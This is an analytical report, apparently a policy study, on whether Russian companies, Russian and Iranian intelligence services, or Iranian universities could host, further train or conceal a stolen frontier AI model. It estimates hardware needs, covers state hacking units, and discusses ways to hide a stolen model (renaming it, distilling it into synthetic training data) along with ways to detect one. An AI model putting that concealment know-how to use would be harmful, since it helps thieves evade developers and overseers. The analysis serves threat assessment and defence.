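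There is little outside evidence of GigaChat's abilities. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranked 22nd on MERA's leaderboard of Russian-language tests with a score of 0.712, and Sber's own team submitted the entry. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) describes an exam at the Moscow technical university, whose professors wrote 500 new questions for it. GigaChat answered 76.9% of them correctly and scored 7 out of 10 before a commission of eight scientists. Because the questions were new, the exam is a useful check on Sber's claims about general knowledge. But the university didn't give the same exam to a foreign model, so the result can't be used to estimate how many months GigaChat lags behind foreign models.

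Vedyakhin was more modest by June 2026, when he said that a model built for another country would at first be "not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek" (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*). Six to nine months may be about right for Russia's lag behind some Chinese models, but published scores suggest that it is closer to two years behind American models at software work.

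### What each company could run

Either company could host a stolen model with 2.1 trillion parameters, three times the size of GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, for private use. A few copies would take 16 to 96 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Even 96 is about an eighth of the accelerators in Christofari Neo and less than 3% of the A100s in Yandex's supercomputers, so customers of either company would hardly notice.

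Further training of such a model takes about 320 to 1,000 accelerators for days or weeks. Sber could do this, but it might need all of Christofari Neo, or most of the newer chips it uses to train GigaChat, which would delay its own next model. Yandex could probably set aside one of its three supercomputers and keep training Alice on the others.

Running the stolen model as a public service would be much harder for Sber. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra fits on a single server with eight accelerators, while one copy of the stolen model takes four such servers at the same precision. If Sber replaced GigaChat with it, the company would have to buy several times as much hardware or turn most users away. Sber recently made its main model about 40% smaller, and Vedyakhin named compression as the next step for the industry. This shift makes sense for a company short of accelerators, and it would make a very large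 stolen model awkward to sell.

Yandex would have the same difficulty with Alice, whose chat service had 19 million weekly users in December 2025. If five million of them used it on a given day, serving them with a 2.1-trillion-parameter model would take an estimated 5,000 accelerators at least, and possibly more than 30,000. Yandex's three supercomputers have 3,700 in total, many of which it needs for training.

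Business customers would be easier to serve. Yandex Cloud's 597 billion tokens over six months average about 38,000 a second. SK Telecom got 20,300 tokens a second from one server with a model about the size of GigaChat 3.1 Ultra. At that rate, two servers could in principle carry Yandex Cloud's average load. But business use peaks during working hours, older chips are slower, and producing answers takes longer than reading questions. If these factors together raised the requirement fiftyfold, Yandex would need about 800 accelerators, which is a large but not impossible share of its hardware. It could serve a few dozen selected clients with far fewer.

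| | Sber | Yandex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in its named supercomputers | About 1,200 V100s and 800 A100s | About 3,700 A100s |
| Newer chips | 32 H100s on record, probably at least several hundred | Some, in unknown numbers |
| Private use of a 2.1-trillion-parameter model | Yes, with little effect on customers | Yes, with little effect on customers |
| Further training | Yes, but its own models would be delayed | Yes, probably on one supercomputer |
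| Service for selected businesses | Yes, for a limited number | Yes, for a limited number |
| Service for all its users | No, without many more chips | No, without many more chips |

These judgements would change if either company had a few thousand unreported H100s. This is possible because Russian companies treat information about their data centres as confidential, as Bryanski notes. There may also be fewer working chips than reported, since the oldest Christofari machine is seven years old.

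### Reasons to do it, and reasons not to

Sber has a good commercial reason to want a better model. It sells access to GigaChat over the internet, and in 2026 it also began leasing servers with the model installed, on 36-month contracts, as www1.ru's *Sber launches AI servers for lease* (2026) reported. Gref has said he wants the bank to lead the market for AI services and that it might buy data-centre companies, according to Kommersant's *Глава Сбербанка допустил покупку игроков на рынке дата-центров* (2026). A model that could do long software tasks would improve all of Sber's AI products and fill the clearest gap in the bank's own test results. Yandex has a similar reason, since some of its cloud customers are choosing Chinese models over Russian ones.

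The prospect of state support is the other reason Sber or Yandex might host a stolen model. Putin has said that Russian models can serve in sensitive areas such as government operations and defence. A company that offered officials a model far better than the current GigaChat could expect contracts, money and perhaps priority for whatever chips reach the country. Sber depends on the state more than Yandex does, because the state controls it and buys much of what GigaChat produces. Either company might have little choice if the intelligence services ordered it to host a stolen model.

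Hosting a stolen model would be risky for both companies because they sell their models partly on where they come from. Vedyakhin has argued that Russia needs two or three original models rather than "retrained foreign models" for public services, health care and education. Sber says its own team built all of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on a domestic architecture (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). It also offers other countries "sovereign AI" that matches their values. If anyone found out that either company was using a stolen American model, it could no longer credibly make these claims, and government buyers could fairly ask what else might be hidden in the model's weights.

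Official rules might also forbid the use of a stolen model. Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026) reports that the state oil company Rosneft objected to a requirement that only Russian companies develop and train models, using Russian data, calling it technically unworkable. If the government insists on this rule, a stolen model could qualify only if its host lied about its origin. If the government accepts Rosneft's objection, companies can legally use Chinese open-weight models and have less need to steal.

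Further sanctions would hurt Yandex more than Sber. American and European sanctions have already cut Sber off from most Western business, while Yandex has more foreign business to protect, especially in Kazakhstan, where the president called it the country's biggest employer. Both companies also need Chinese hardware, and a supplier that sells chips to a known user of stolen American weights would risk penalties too. Beijing would presumably react worse if the weights came from a Chinese developer.

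A public product based on stolen weights does not seem worthwhile for either company. Quiet internal use is cheaper and safer. Engineers could use the stolen model to write code or to produce synthetic text for training the company's own model. Sber already trains on trillions of synthetic tokens. Either company would then release a model it had trained itself, and outsiders could not easily tell that some of its ability came from the stolen one.

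### Could a company hide the model in its own product?

Renaming a stolen model would be trivial. Sber's settings for GigaChat already include a hidden instruction that identifies the model as GigaChat, created by Sber. A developer who suspects theft would learn little by asking the model who made it. Even an answer naming another company would prove little, because models trained on internet text sometimes give the wrong company's name.

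A sudden improvement in a model's performance is weak evidence of theft. GigaChat's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.6 to 42.6 in about four months, and someone who saw only those scores might suspect theft. Sber gives an ordinary explanation, that it changed the architecture and added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Sber also published the base model and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, so researchers can see how the model developed. A similar improvement would be more suspicious if the developer published nothing.

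Outsiders have the best chance of detecting a stolen model if its weights are published. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and alleged that Huawei had copied Qwen. Huawei denied it. Such a comparison may not settle the matter, but a developer could compare its own secret weights with those of any model Sber releases. To hide a stolen model, Sber would have to stop publishing its best models, and customers would notice. Sber's leased servers would also put a copy of the stolen weights on other companies' premises. Yandex could hide a stolen model more easily because it already keeps its main model closed.

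Even if a Russian company didn't publish the model's weights, the original developer could look for evidence of theft by sending thousands of unusual questions to both models and checking for the same rare mistakes. It could also compare how the two services count tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's fixed vocabulary. If the Russian service always split odd strings of text into the same number of tokens as an American model, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. These checks work only if the suspected model answers questions from outsiders. If fifty Sber engineers were using it on an internal network, one of them would be the most likely source of discovery.

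## The GRU, the SVR and other Russian state bodies

If Sber or Yandex ever ran a stolen American model, an intelligence service would probably have supplied it. Three Russian services break into foreign networks: the GRU, the SVR and the Federal Security Service (FSB), which mainly handles security inside Russia. Foreign governments have described these services' hacking in detail, but no one has published a comparable account of the services' computers.

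### The GRU's hacking units

Unit 26165, which security companies call APT28 or Fancy Bear, is the GRU's main unit for stealing information. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve GRU officers from Units 26165 and 74455 over the theft and release of Democratic Party documents in 2016. The unit's hackers sometimes travel to their targets. Earlier in 2018 Dutch intelligence had caught a GRU team in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

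More recently, Unit 26165 has run a spying campaign against technology companies and companies that move aid to Ukraine, according to the FBI's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint advisory with allied agencies. The hackers looked for information such as train schedules and shipping manifests.

Such a unit would want help with break-ins, but it might benefit more from a model to translate and sort what it steals. If it stole 200,000 emails in several languages, each about 500 tokens long, a model the size of GigaChat 3.1 Ultra could read them all in about 80 minutes at the speed SK Telecom measured on one server.

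Unit 74455, also called Sandworm, specialises in sabotage. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers over attacks on targets including Ukraine's power grid and the 2018 Winter Olympics. Hackers trying to sabotage a power station have to understand industrial equipment they may never have seen, so a model that could read manuals and find flaws in unfamiliar code would save them time.

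Unit 29155 took up hacking later. The NSA (2024) and its partners linked it to cyber operations since at least 2020. The American agencies also consider it responsible for attempted coups, sabotage, influence operations and assassination attempts in Europe, according to their advisory as quoted by Cyber Daily. *Russia-linked GRU Unit 29155 targeted critical infrastructure globally* (Paganini, 2024) notes that the unit's hackers operate independently of the other two units and have used WhisperGate, a program that destroys data, against Ukrainian organisations since January 2022. The FBI assessed that they were junior officers who were still gaining experience and relied partly on criminals. A model that writes and corrects code would help such hackers a great deal, but they are less likely than Unit 26165 to steal one.

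### The SVR and the FSB

The SVR's hackers, known as APT29, Cozy Bear or Midnight Blizzard, have the best record for this kind of theft. During the SolarWinds campaign they stole "red team tools", programs that imitate attacks, from an American security company, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021). In 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused the group of trying to steal research on Covid-19 vaccines. Microsoft disclosed in March 2024 that the group had used information from its email system to access some of its source code.

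The SVR already has practice with source code, the kind of target most similar to model weights, since both are valuable files that a technology company keeps on its internal network. It mainly wants to stay inside foreign governments unnoticed and read their correspondence. It would use a model for this much as Unit 26165 would, but with more emphasis on working out which officials and messages matter.

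The FSB hacks foreign targets too. In 2023 American agencies attributed Snake, a spying program found in more than 50 countries, to the FSB's Center 16. The FSB might also want a model for surveillance in Russia, where it has far more recorded speech and text than its staff can review.

All of these uses are inferred from what the services have done before. Neither the indictments nor the advisories discuss plans to run a stolen model.

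### What computers they might have

The three services publish nothing about their accelerators, and no outsider has published a count. This is only weak evidence that they have none. A few copies of a 2.1-trillion-parameter model need at most 96 accelerators, which fit in twelve servers. At 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, they would draw 144 kilowatts, about as much as a large office building. They would not show up in satellite images, and an intelligence service has no reason to enter them in a supercomputer ranking.

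In July 2026 the defence ministry, which the GRU belongs to, confirmed for the first time that military command bodies use a large language model, but gave no details of its design or scale, Kommersant reported. By late November more than 2,000 people in over 35 central command bodies had access, according to Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек*. The ministry has not said whether the GRU is one of those bodies.

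The model searches Russian legislation and drafts short summaries. It runs on a network for documents marked "for official use", a lower level of protection than state secrecy. More than 1,400 people can also use a separate platform of AI agents, which process documents and tables. But Inc. Russia reports that the ministry is still building the infrastructure to run language models on a closed network. Intelligence work would presumably need a network at least that isolated.

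Serving this many users does not necessarily require a large data centre. If one user in a hundred is waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, a single server like SK Telecom's could handle them all. By its own account, the ministry can run some model for its own staff, but that model may be much smaller than GigaChat.

ERA, the Defence Ministry's technology park on the Black Sea, is the closest publicly known link between the GRU's hackers and military AI research. The U.S. Treasury reported in 2021 that ERA housed GRU units responsible for offensive cyber and information operations. RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling* lists AI and information security among ERA's sixteen research fields. It also describes eight military science units there, staffed by conscripts, and more than 100 partner organisations. The ministry also set up an AI department in 2021, but neither the department nor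 ERA has published figures for its accelerators.

Much of the ministry's AI work concerns drones, which is poor preparation for hosting a frontier model. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) explains that drones need small onboard chips, such as Nvidia's Jetson, while large language models need data-centre chips like the H100. An engineer who fits a small vision model onto a drone may never have split a terabyte of weights across several servers.

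The FSB has a more relevant institute in Kvant, which helped build a series of Russian supercomputers around 2000. A 2010 government decree put Kvant under the FSB's supervision, and by April 2017 it was the prime contractor on a project for the service, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Federal Security Service Enablers*. This suggests the FSB can call on people who understand large computers. Which accelerators Kvant has now is not public.

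### University machines

Universities disclose more about their hardware. The Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow has a supercomputer, cHARISMa, which ranks tenth in Russia at 3.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). HSE University (2026) says a second machine, due by the end of 2026, will exceed 360 petaflops.

The new machine's 360-petaflop figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which suits language models. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower, so the machine is not a hundred times more powerful for every purpose. HSE has not named the chips. Nvidia advertises 9 or 18 petaflops at 4 bits for a B200, depending on how it counts operations on zeros, so 20 to 40 B200s would provide 360 petaflops. Even 20 would have about 3,600 GB of memory, enough to hold a 2.1-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. The state telecommunications company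 Rostelecom will house the machine in its data centre.

Moscow State University has a larger machine, MSU-270. The university's rector claimed a speed of 400 petaflops when he announced it in August 2023, according to T-invariant's *“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills* (2024). If the chips are H100s, that speed would take between 100 and 400 of them, depending on the precision. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Russia's AI strategy plans to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops (73 petaflops) to one exaflop by 2030. One university cannot have had more than five times the country's starting capacity, so the two figures must measure different things.

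MSU-270, a supercomputer at Moscow State University, might suit a secret project. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that the university reserves it for AI and lets only a small circle use it. The report places the machine under an institute headed by Katerina Tikhonova, whom it identifies as Vladimir Putin's daughter, and says that the FSB controls a system for vetting civilian research. The account of who may use the machine comes from anonymous scientists, who have an obvious grievance because their own older supercomputer often fails.

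According to JINR's *Strengthening collaboration in supercomputing with Russia’s leading university* (2026), a scientist from another institute toured the computing centre in February 2026 and discussed connecting equipment to it. The tour doesn't show that outsiders can use the machine, but a site hosting a stolen model would be unlikely to allow one. No public evidence connects either university's machine to GRU or SVR operations.

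### Contractors and the duty to help

American sanctions cases show that the services already depend on outside specialists. In 2021 the Treasury sanctioned Pasit, a technology company, and SVA, a state research institute, saying that both did research and development for the SVR's hacking. It said that two security companies, Neobit and AST, supported the operations of all three services. Digital Security, which it sanctioned in 2018, had worked on a project to increase Russia's offensive cyber capabilities.

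Some of the companies disputed the charges. Embedi, which the Treasury described as owned or controlled by Digital Security, denied any connection with the Russian government (Nextgov/FCW, *Treasury hits infosec vendors with Russia-related sanctions*, 2018). Positive Technologies, a larger security company on the 2021 list, called its sanctions groundless (Freifeld, Reuters). The Treasury published its conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Even if it was right about every company, it described people who develop hacking tools and did not say that any of them had large numbers of accelerators.

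Russian law also lets the state compel help from companies that do have them. The 1995 law on the FSB obliges organisations to assist the service in its duties and lets it place officers inside a company with the management's consent. A 2022 amendment to the law on defence allows the government to declare special economic measures during military operations abroad. While these measures apply, companies may not refuse state contracts that support those operations. This amendment suits the GRU better than the SVR because the GRU is part of the armed forces.

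These duties leave some room for negotiation. In 2019 the Russian newspaper RBC reported that the FSB had demanded encryption keys for Yandex's email and file storage, and that Yandex had not handed them over. Yandex argued that the law did not require access to all its users' data. Within days the company and officials said they had found a solution, but they did not publish its terms. Yandex was then part of a group listed in New York, but its present owners are Russian investors, who would find it harder to refuse.

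The defence ministry apparently considers the existing rules inadequate for routine work with private developers. Kommersant reported in July 2026 that the ministry was drafting a law on "civil-military integration" that would create a way to involve them, and was setting up an office at ERA for this purpose. None of these rules mentions stolen AI models, but the government controls Sber and would hardly need a specific rule to have it host one.

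### How the Soviet Union shared out stolen technology

Russia has an older precedent for passing stolen technology from spies to engineers. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) coordinated the arms industry. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a 1985 CIA paper, describes how the VPK collected requests from the ministries that built weapons, approved and funded them, and assigned them to collectors. The main collectors were the GRU and the KGB, whose foreign branch later became the SVR. The stolen documents and equipment then went to the ministries that could use them. By the CIA's account, the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year around 1980, and collectors met about a third of them.

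Much of what Western governments knew about this system came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he gave France some 4,000 documents, including lists of what the commission wanted and what it had received.

In the Soviet system, ministries requested particular items that their engineers could use, and the Military-Industrial Commission could settle competing claims, so the agency that stole a technology did not usually decide who would use it. Russia still has a Military-Industrial Commission, and Putin told it in April 2025 to give priority to building domestic AI into military command systems, according to Bondar. There is no public evidence that the commission distributes stolen technology today. If it did, or if another office close to Putin took on that role, Sber could receive a model that the SVR had stolen, even if neither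 organization had planned the transfer.

The precedent is less useful for predicting what would happen next, because Soviet industry mainly wanted designs to copy. Soviet factories made computers modelled on IBM's System/360 for about two decades. Once engineers had worked out how to build one, they no longer needed the American original, and several factories could use the same drawings at once.

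An engineer can't read model weights like a drawing and produce a new model from them, and a stolen model needs accelerators whenever it runs. If the VPK had sent copies of a stolen model to twelve ministries, each would have needed its own suitable hardware, and every extra copy would have increased the risk of a leak. It makes more sense to keep the weights in one place and give each ministry an account.

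Synthetic training text from a stolen model is easier to share than the model itself. A host could give the same text to Sber, Yandex and several institutes, much as the Soviet state shared foreign technology. Each could then train on the text and stop depending on the stolen model, as a Soviet factory stopped depending on a foreign sample once it had learned from it.

Farewell's documents also helped the CIA sabotage the system. Gus Weiss, a White House official at the time, later wrote that the agency used the shopping lists to supply altered designs and faulty chips. Officers who know that history might reasonably wonder whether a stolen model had been planted, and would want specialists to examine it before anyone relied on it.

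### Three ways to host a stolen model

**The service keeps the model.** The main argument for this is secrecy. A GRU or SVR unit could keep a few copies on an isolated network without outsiders learning what it had stolen or what it was asking the model. Private use takes only five to ten staff. The services could probably find them, although at least 100,000 technologists had left Russia by December 2022, according to DFRLab's *Russia's digital tech isolationism* (2024).

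These bodies could also obtain the hardware. T-invariant thinks Russia can import moderate quantities of older chips unofficially, and its reporting on MSU-270 suggests that a state institution has bought Nvidia chips this way. Twelve servers would still be a noticeable share of current supply if Kodik's estimate of dozens of imported servers in 2026 is right.

Rivalry between the GRU and the SVR could mean that each needs its own stolen model. When the security company CrowdStrike investigated the Democratic Party breach in 2016, it found both the GRU's APT28 and the SVR's APT29 in the network and no sign that they were cooperating. If the SVR stole a model and refused to share it, the GRU would have to steal its own or ask the Kremlin to intervene.

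A state institute such as Kvant or SVA could run the stolen model. Such an institute already works with secret material, and it could serve several agencies from one set of machines. Its engineers could also learn the model's quirks, which a hacking unit might not want to spend time on. If the US Treasury is right about Neobit and AST, a contractor can work for all three services despite their rivalry.

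Institutes have weaknesses too. RUSI describes corruption, heavy bureaucracy and a loss of expertise in Russian defence research. Bondar found that AI in Russia works best at companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have more data and test their software in everyday use. An institute might keep a stolen model running but get little use out of it.

A stolen American model would also break Putin's November 2025 rule that defence and the security services must rely entirely on domestic AI. But the defence ministry can test tools that the normal rules don't yet allow. Deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin told Kommersant that the ministry can run "military-technical experiments" with a limited number of users on a separate part of its network. An institute could use the same procedure to test a stolen model without presenting it as Russian.

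**Sber or Yandex hosts the model in a closed facility.** The company would isolate a room of servers from its other systems and assign a few engineers with security clearance. The intelligence service would send its requests over a protected line or place its own officers in the building. Either company could do this with little effect on its customers. The Defence Ministry takes a similar approach with other difficult projects. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said in June 2026 that the ministry was developing AI for air defence with civilian companies (Teslova, 2026, *Russian defense minister says Moscow developing AI system*).

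The drawback for the SVR is that more people would know about the model. Even if the company's engineers never saw the SVR's questions, they would know that the model existed and roughly how heavily the SVR used it. The FSB would probably find out too, since it has much more influence than the SVR over companies inside Russia.

A state institute seems the most likely permanent host for private use, though the evidence is thin. It offers more secrecy than a company and more engineering skill than a hacking unit. The service that stole the model might run it first, if only to check that the files work.

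Further training of a 2.1-trillion-parameter model takes at least 320 accelerators and experience that only a few Russian organisations have shown in public. MSU-270 might have barely enough chips by the highest estimate, but Sber and Yandex have both the machines and the people. An intelligence service that wanted to improve a stolen model would have good reason to involve one of them. It could also borrow a few of their engineers and keep the weights in its own building, which would be much harder for an outsider to notice.

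## Iran's Revolutionary Guard and universities

Iran has no counterpart to Sber or Yandex. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future expected the government to drive the country's AI development, partly because Iran had no flourishing private AI sector. The most capable host known to outsiders was a university computing centre in Tehran, until an air strike wrecked it in April 2026.

### The Guard and the other security bodies

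The IRGC is separate from Iran's regular army, and the supreme leader appoints its commanders. Security companies link its Intelligence Organization to APT42, a hacking group that wins targets' trust and then steals their passwords. Another arm, the Cyber-Electronic Command, attacks industrial equipment. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six of its officials after hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers broke into controllers at American water utilities.

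The Guard also has its own university and its own engineers, including a research organisation that the United States sanctioned in 2017 over work on ballistic missiles. Imam Hossein University trains the Guard's personnel and does research on missiles and cyber warfare, according to the Hoover Institution's *Iran's S&T Ecosystem* (2025). The defence ministry has a similar institution, Malek Ashtar University of Technology, whose president is often a senior officer. The UN Security Council sanctioned Malek Ashtar in 2010, saying it had absorbed research groups from a centre that inspectors wanted to ask about nuclear weapons work.

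The Ministry of Intelligence is Iran's main civilian intelligence agency. American agencies said in 2022 that the hacking group MuddyWater belonged to it. The Hoover Institution notes that the ministry and the IRGC Intelligence Organization often work in the same areas, and that rivalry and weak coordination make both less efficient. The two Iranian agencies would probably have to compete for the same few machines to host a stolen model, whereas two Russian services might each find twelve servers for one.

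None of these bodies publishes anything about its accelerators. The IRGC has business interests in telecommunications, and in 2009 a consortium linked to it bought control of the national telephone company. A telephone company has buildings, electricity and network engineers, but not necessarily AI chips.

### The civilian universities

The civilian universities that matter most here are Sharif, the University of Tehran and Amirkabir University of Technology, all in Tehran. Sharif admits the students who score highest in the national entrance exam. The Hoover Institution reports that civilian laboratories also work on drones, missiles and air defence, often as part of wider academic projects. This gives the armed forces access to more and better researchers than their own universities have.

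The case against Sharif is the most detailed. The European Union sanctioned the university in 2012, but the EU's General Court annulled the decision in July 2014 after Sharif challenged it. The EU sanctioned Sharif again that November, this time citing specific agreements, including one with the IRGC Air Force, and the court upheld the new listing in 2016. Sources disagree about who else has sanctioned Sharif. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*, a reprinted New York Times report, names the United States and Britain, while Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) names Britain and Japan.

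Less public evidence links the other two universities to military work. The University of Tehran has built an AI assistant for the oil ministry. Amirkabir houses Simorgh, a supercomputer that the government unveiled in 2021. Its claimed speed is 0.56 petaflops, about a sixth that of HSE's existing machine in Moscow.

A civilian university would also be a poor place to keep a secret. Its staff must appear loyal, but many privately disagree with the state, according to the Hoover Institution, while the military universities screen everyone before admission and monitor them afterwards. A student newsletter at Amirkabir has reported on military research at other campuses, including a building at Isfahan University of Technology that its source said had long been closed to ordinary students. A room of guarded servers at Sharif might attract the same attention.

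### The Mabna case

Iranian hackers have stolen data for the Guard and passed it to universities before. In March 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected with the Mabna Institute, a company founded in about 2013 to get foreign research for Iranian universities. According to the indictment, the company's hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' email accounts and broke into about 8,000 of them, at 144 American universities and 176 universities in 21 other countries.

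The hackers copied at least 31.5 terabytes of journals, theses, electronic books and other academic material between 2013 and 2017, according to the indictment. Prosecutors estimated that American universities had paid about $3.4 billion for access to this material. They said Mabna carried out many of the break-ins for the IRGC and others for Iranian government and university clients. Two websites, Megapaper and Gigapaper, sold the stolen material to customers in Iran, including public universities. The nine men have not stood trial, and Iran rejected the charges. Within months of the charges, the security company Secureworks linked the same group to new fake login pages for 76 universities.

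Mabna took 31.5 terabytes of data, more than 15 times the size of a two-terabyte file of model weights. But it did so over more than four years, through thousands of accounts, from libraries that exist to let people download things. Developers keep a frontier model's weights in a few places that they guard and monitor, so the case is weak evidence that the same people could steal them.

The Mabna case is more useful for understanding what happens after a theft. A contractor acted as the intermediary between the Guard and the universities, and the universities received material they could use. Gigapaper also sold logins to professors' accounts, which let customers use foreign libraries directly. Universities without accelerators would have to use a stolen model in a similar way, through accounts sold or lent by one host. If the host advertised the accounts on a website, as Gigapaper did, foreign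 agencies would soon find out.

### What Iran announced, and what it had

Iranian officials announced a great deal of AI hardware in 2025. According to CISTC's *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran* (2025), the vice-presidency for science and technology, headed by Hossein Afshin, said it had spent a significant part of its resources on GPUs in the Iranian year ending in March 2025, but it gave no figure. bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025) reports a separate allocation of $115.6 million for AI research and development, $100 million of it in loans.

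The main product was a national AI platform, which Sharif built with the vice-presidency. Officials showed a prototype at a ceremony on 15 March 2025 and promised a final version within a year. Nearly 100 researchers and other specialists worked on it, according to Iran International. At the ceremony, Hossein Asadi, the head of Sharif's computing centre, admitted that Iran was doing poorly in AI compared with its neighbours.

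Later in 2025 Afshin promised a national "GPU farm", a central site for training models. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reports that he said the equipment had already been bought. A limited trial service for selected companies and universities began in October, but no public source gives the number or type of GPUs it uses.

There is better evidence that the platform itself worked. Asadi said in January 2026 that 50 to 60 organisations were using it, and that demand had grown because of cuts to Iran's international internet connection. The platform was close to its limit. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران* (2026), it offered more than 20 language models, including the foreign open-weight models Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. These are still Sharif's own claims, but they concern named models and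 a service that other organisations could use.

The same article puts the capacity of Iran's AI infrastructure at about 10 petaflops and says the government planned to reach 300 to 400 in 2026. As with HSE's new machine, such figures mean little without the precision, which the article does not give. CNews' *«Е-Флопс» и «АМДтехнологи» создали суперкомпьютер для решения ИИ-задач* (2026) describes a Russian machine with 22 servers, or 176 H100s, that its builders rate at more than 11 petaflops for 64-bit arithmetic and more than 700 for 8-bit arithmetic. The Iranian figures could therefore mean very different numbers of chips:

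| Claimed speed | H100s needed at 64 bits | H100s needed at 8 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 petaflops (existing) | About 160 | About 3 |
| 300 to 400 petaflops (planned for 2026) | 4,800 to 6,400 | 75 to 100 |

If the planned figure meant 4,800 H100s, they would cost $144 million at about $30,000 each, not counting servers, cables or cooling. That is more than the whole allocation for AI research, although private firms were also supposed to contribute, so officials were probably using a lower precision for the plan. If they used the same precision for the existing 10 petaflops, all of Iran's AI infrastructure was equal to between a few and a few dozen H100s.

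Older chips would offer more memory for the same speed. Ten petaflops at 16 bits takes about ten H100s or about 80 V100s, the chips in Sber's first supercomputer. The H100s would have 800 GB of memory in total, and the V100s would have 2,560 GB if each had 32 GB. So a system with a low petaflop figure could still have enough memory for a large model, though the model would run slowly.

Turkey is a useful comparison because it can buy chips openly. Its new public platform, EVREN, has 64 Nvidia H200s with 8.8 terabytes of memory and a stated speed of 47.5 petaflops, according to DonanımHaber's *Türkiye'nin yapay zeka platformu EVREN erişime açıldı*. It would be surprising if Iran, which is under sanctions, had built something much larger and never shown it.

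### The strike on Sharif

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Early on 6 April a strike hit Sharif's Information and Communication Technology Center, which housed the national platform. Nobody was killed on the campus, because teaching had moved online.

Asadi told Mehr News Agency that the strike had destroyed all of the centre's equipment. He said its high-performance computing service had 8,000 users at universities, companies and other organisations. An official at the vice-presidency later told Mehr that the GPUs were out of operation but that the software had survived because engineers had kept several backups. Satellite images in Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) confirm heavy damage to a campus building. The damage was still visible on 12 June, but the images cannot show what was in the racks.

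Sharif puts its total losses in the war at about $53 million. If a server with eight modern accelerators cost Iran $500,000, that sum would buy about 100 such servers. Sharif must have lost far fewer, since the total also covers buildings, laboratories and other equipment.

Israel said it would attack infrastructure that the army and the IRGC used inside academic institutions, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). After striking Imam Hossein University, Israel described the campus as "a civilian cover" for weapons development. Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, writes that the bombing also destroyed Sharif's Shahid Rezaei Research Institute, which the United States had sanctioned over alleged links to drone development. The Amirkabir newsletter also said the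 attack had hit parts of Sharif used for drone research.

In an open letter to other university presidents, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said the strike on its computing centre had destroyed servers and decades of research data, and called it an attack on civilian infrastructure. Its president, Massoud Tajrishy, said the centre had spent two years training Persian-language models and served hundreds of companies. He believed the attackers wanted to keep Iran from developing AI. Hearst (2026) reports that many Iranian academics and students see the strikes on some 30 universities as an attempt to destroy the country's technological independence.

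Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike on Sharif, according to The Boston Globe, so neither has published a specific case against the computing centre. The two accounts may both be partly true, because they mostly concern different parts of the university. The sanctions are good evidence that Sharif worked with the military, but neither they nor the thousands of civilian users show whether the IRGC used the GPUs. Amir Rashidi, an Iranian cybersecurity specialist who opposes the government, thought the university probably did have a military role, but said that in Iran "everything has a dual-use function".

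Iran had put much of its known AI hardware in one well-publicised building and lost that hardware in a single night. For a possible host, this loss matters more than the attacker's reasons.

### What Iran has rebuilt

The vice-presidency said in early June that the platform would restart within days, with a more resilient design and computing power from private companies, according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*. On 20 June Afshin announced that it was back in service, ILNA's *سکوی هوش مصنوعی به مدار خدمت بازگشت* (2026) reported. He did not say what hardware it was running on.

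Sharif's president, Tajrishy, gave a different account that autumn. In Mehr News Agency's *حمایت فوری برای بازسازی زیرساخت پردازشی AI؛ قطع ارائه خدمات به ۱۷۰مرکز*, he said that nobody had rebuilt anything because the government had allocated no money. The university had supplied AI computing to about 170 centres, and that service had stopped completely. He rejected claims that other sites had replaced it. Assessors had valued the lost equipment at its depreciated price because a server or GPU was, for example, ten years old, even though it had been working until the strike.

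Both men have an interest in their version, since Afshin is defending his own project and Tajrishy is asking for money. But they may be describing different things. The vice-presidency could have restarted the software on a few borrowed machines, which Afshin could fairly call a return to service. Tajrishy's claim about the hardware is more specific, and the satellite images fit it.

Four banks have agreed to finance the reconstruction of damaged universities within 24 months, which could leave Sharif waiting until autumn 2028. Until then, it pays more than 10.5 billion tomans a month to rent what Tajrishy calls minimal computing capacity, so someone still has machines to rent out.

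The government now expects private firms to supply most of the new capacity. The communications minister told ILNA that more than twelve companies had offered to provide AI computing to state and private customers. Iran created a National AI Organisation under the president in July 2024, but by late 2026 a headquarters chaired by the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, was steering AI policy, and the communications ministry was in charge of computing infrastructure.

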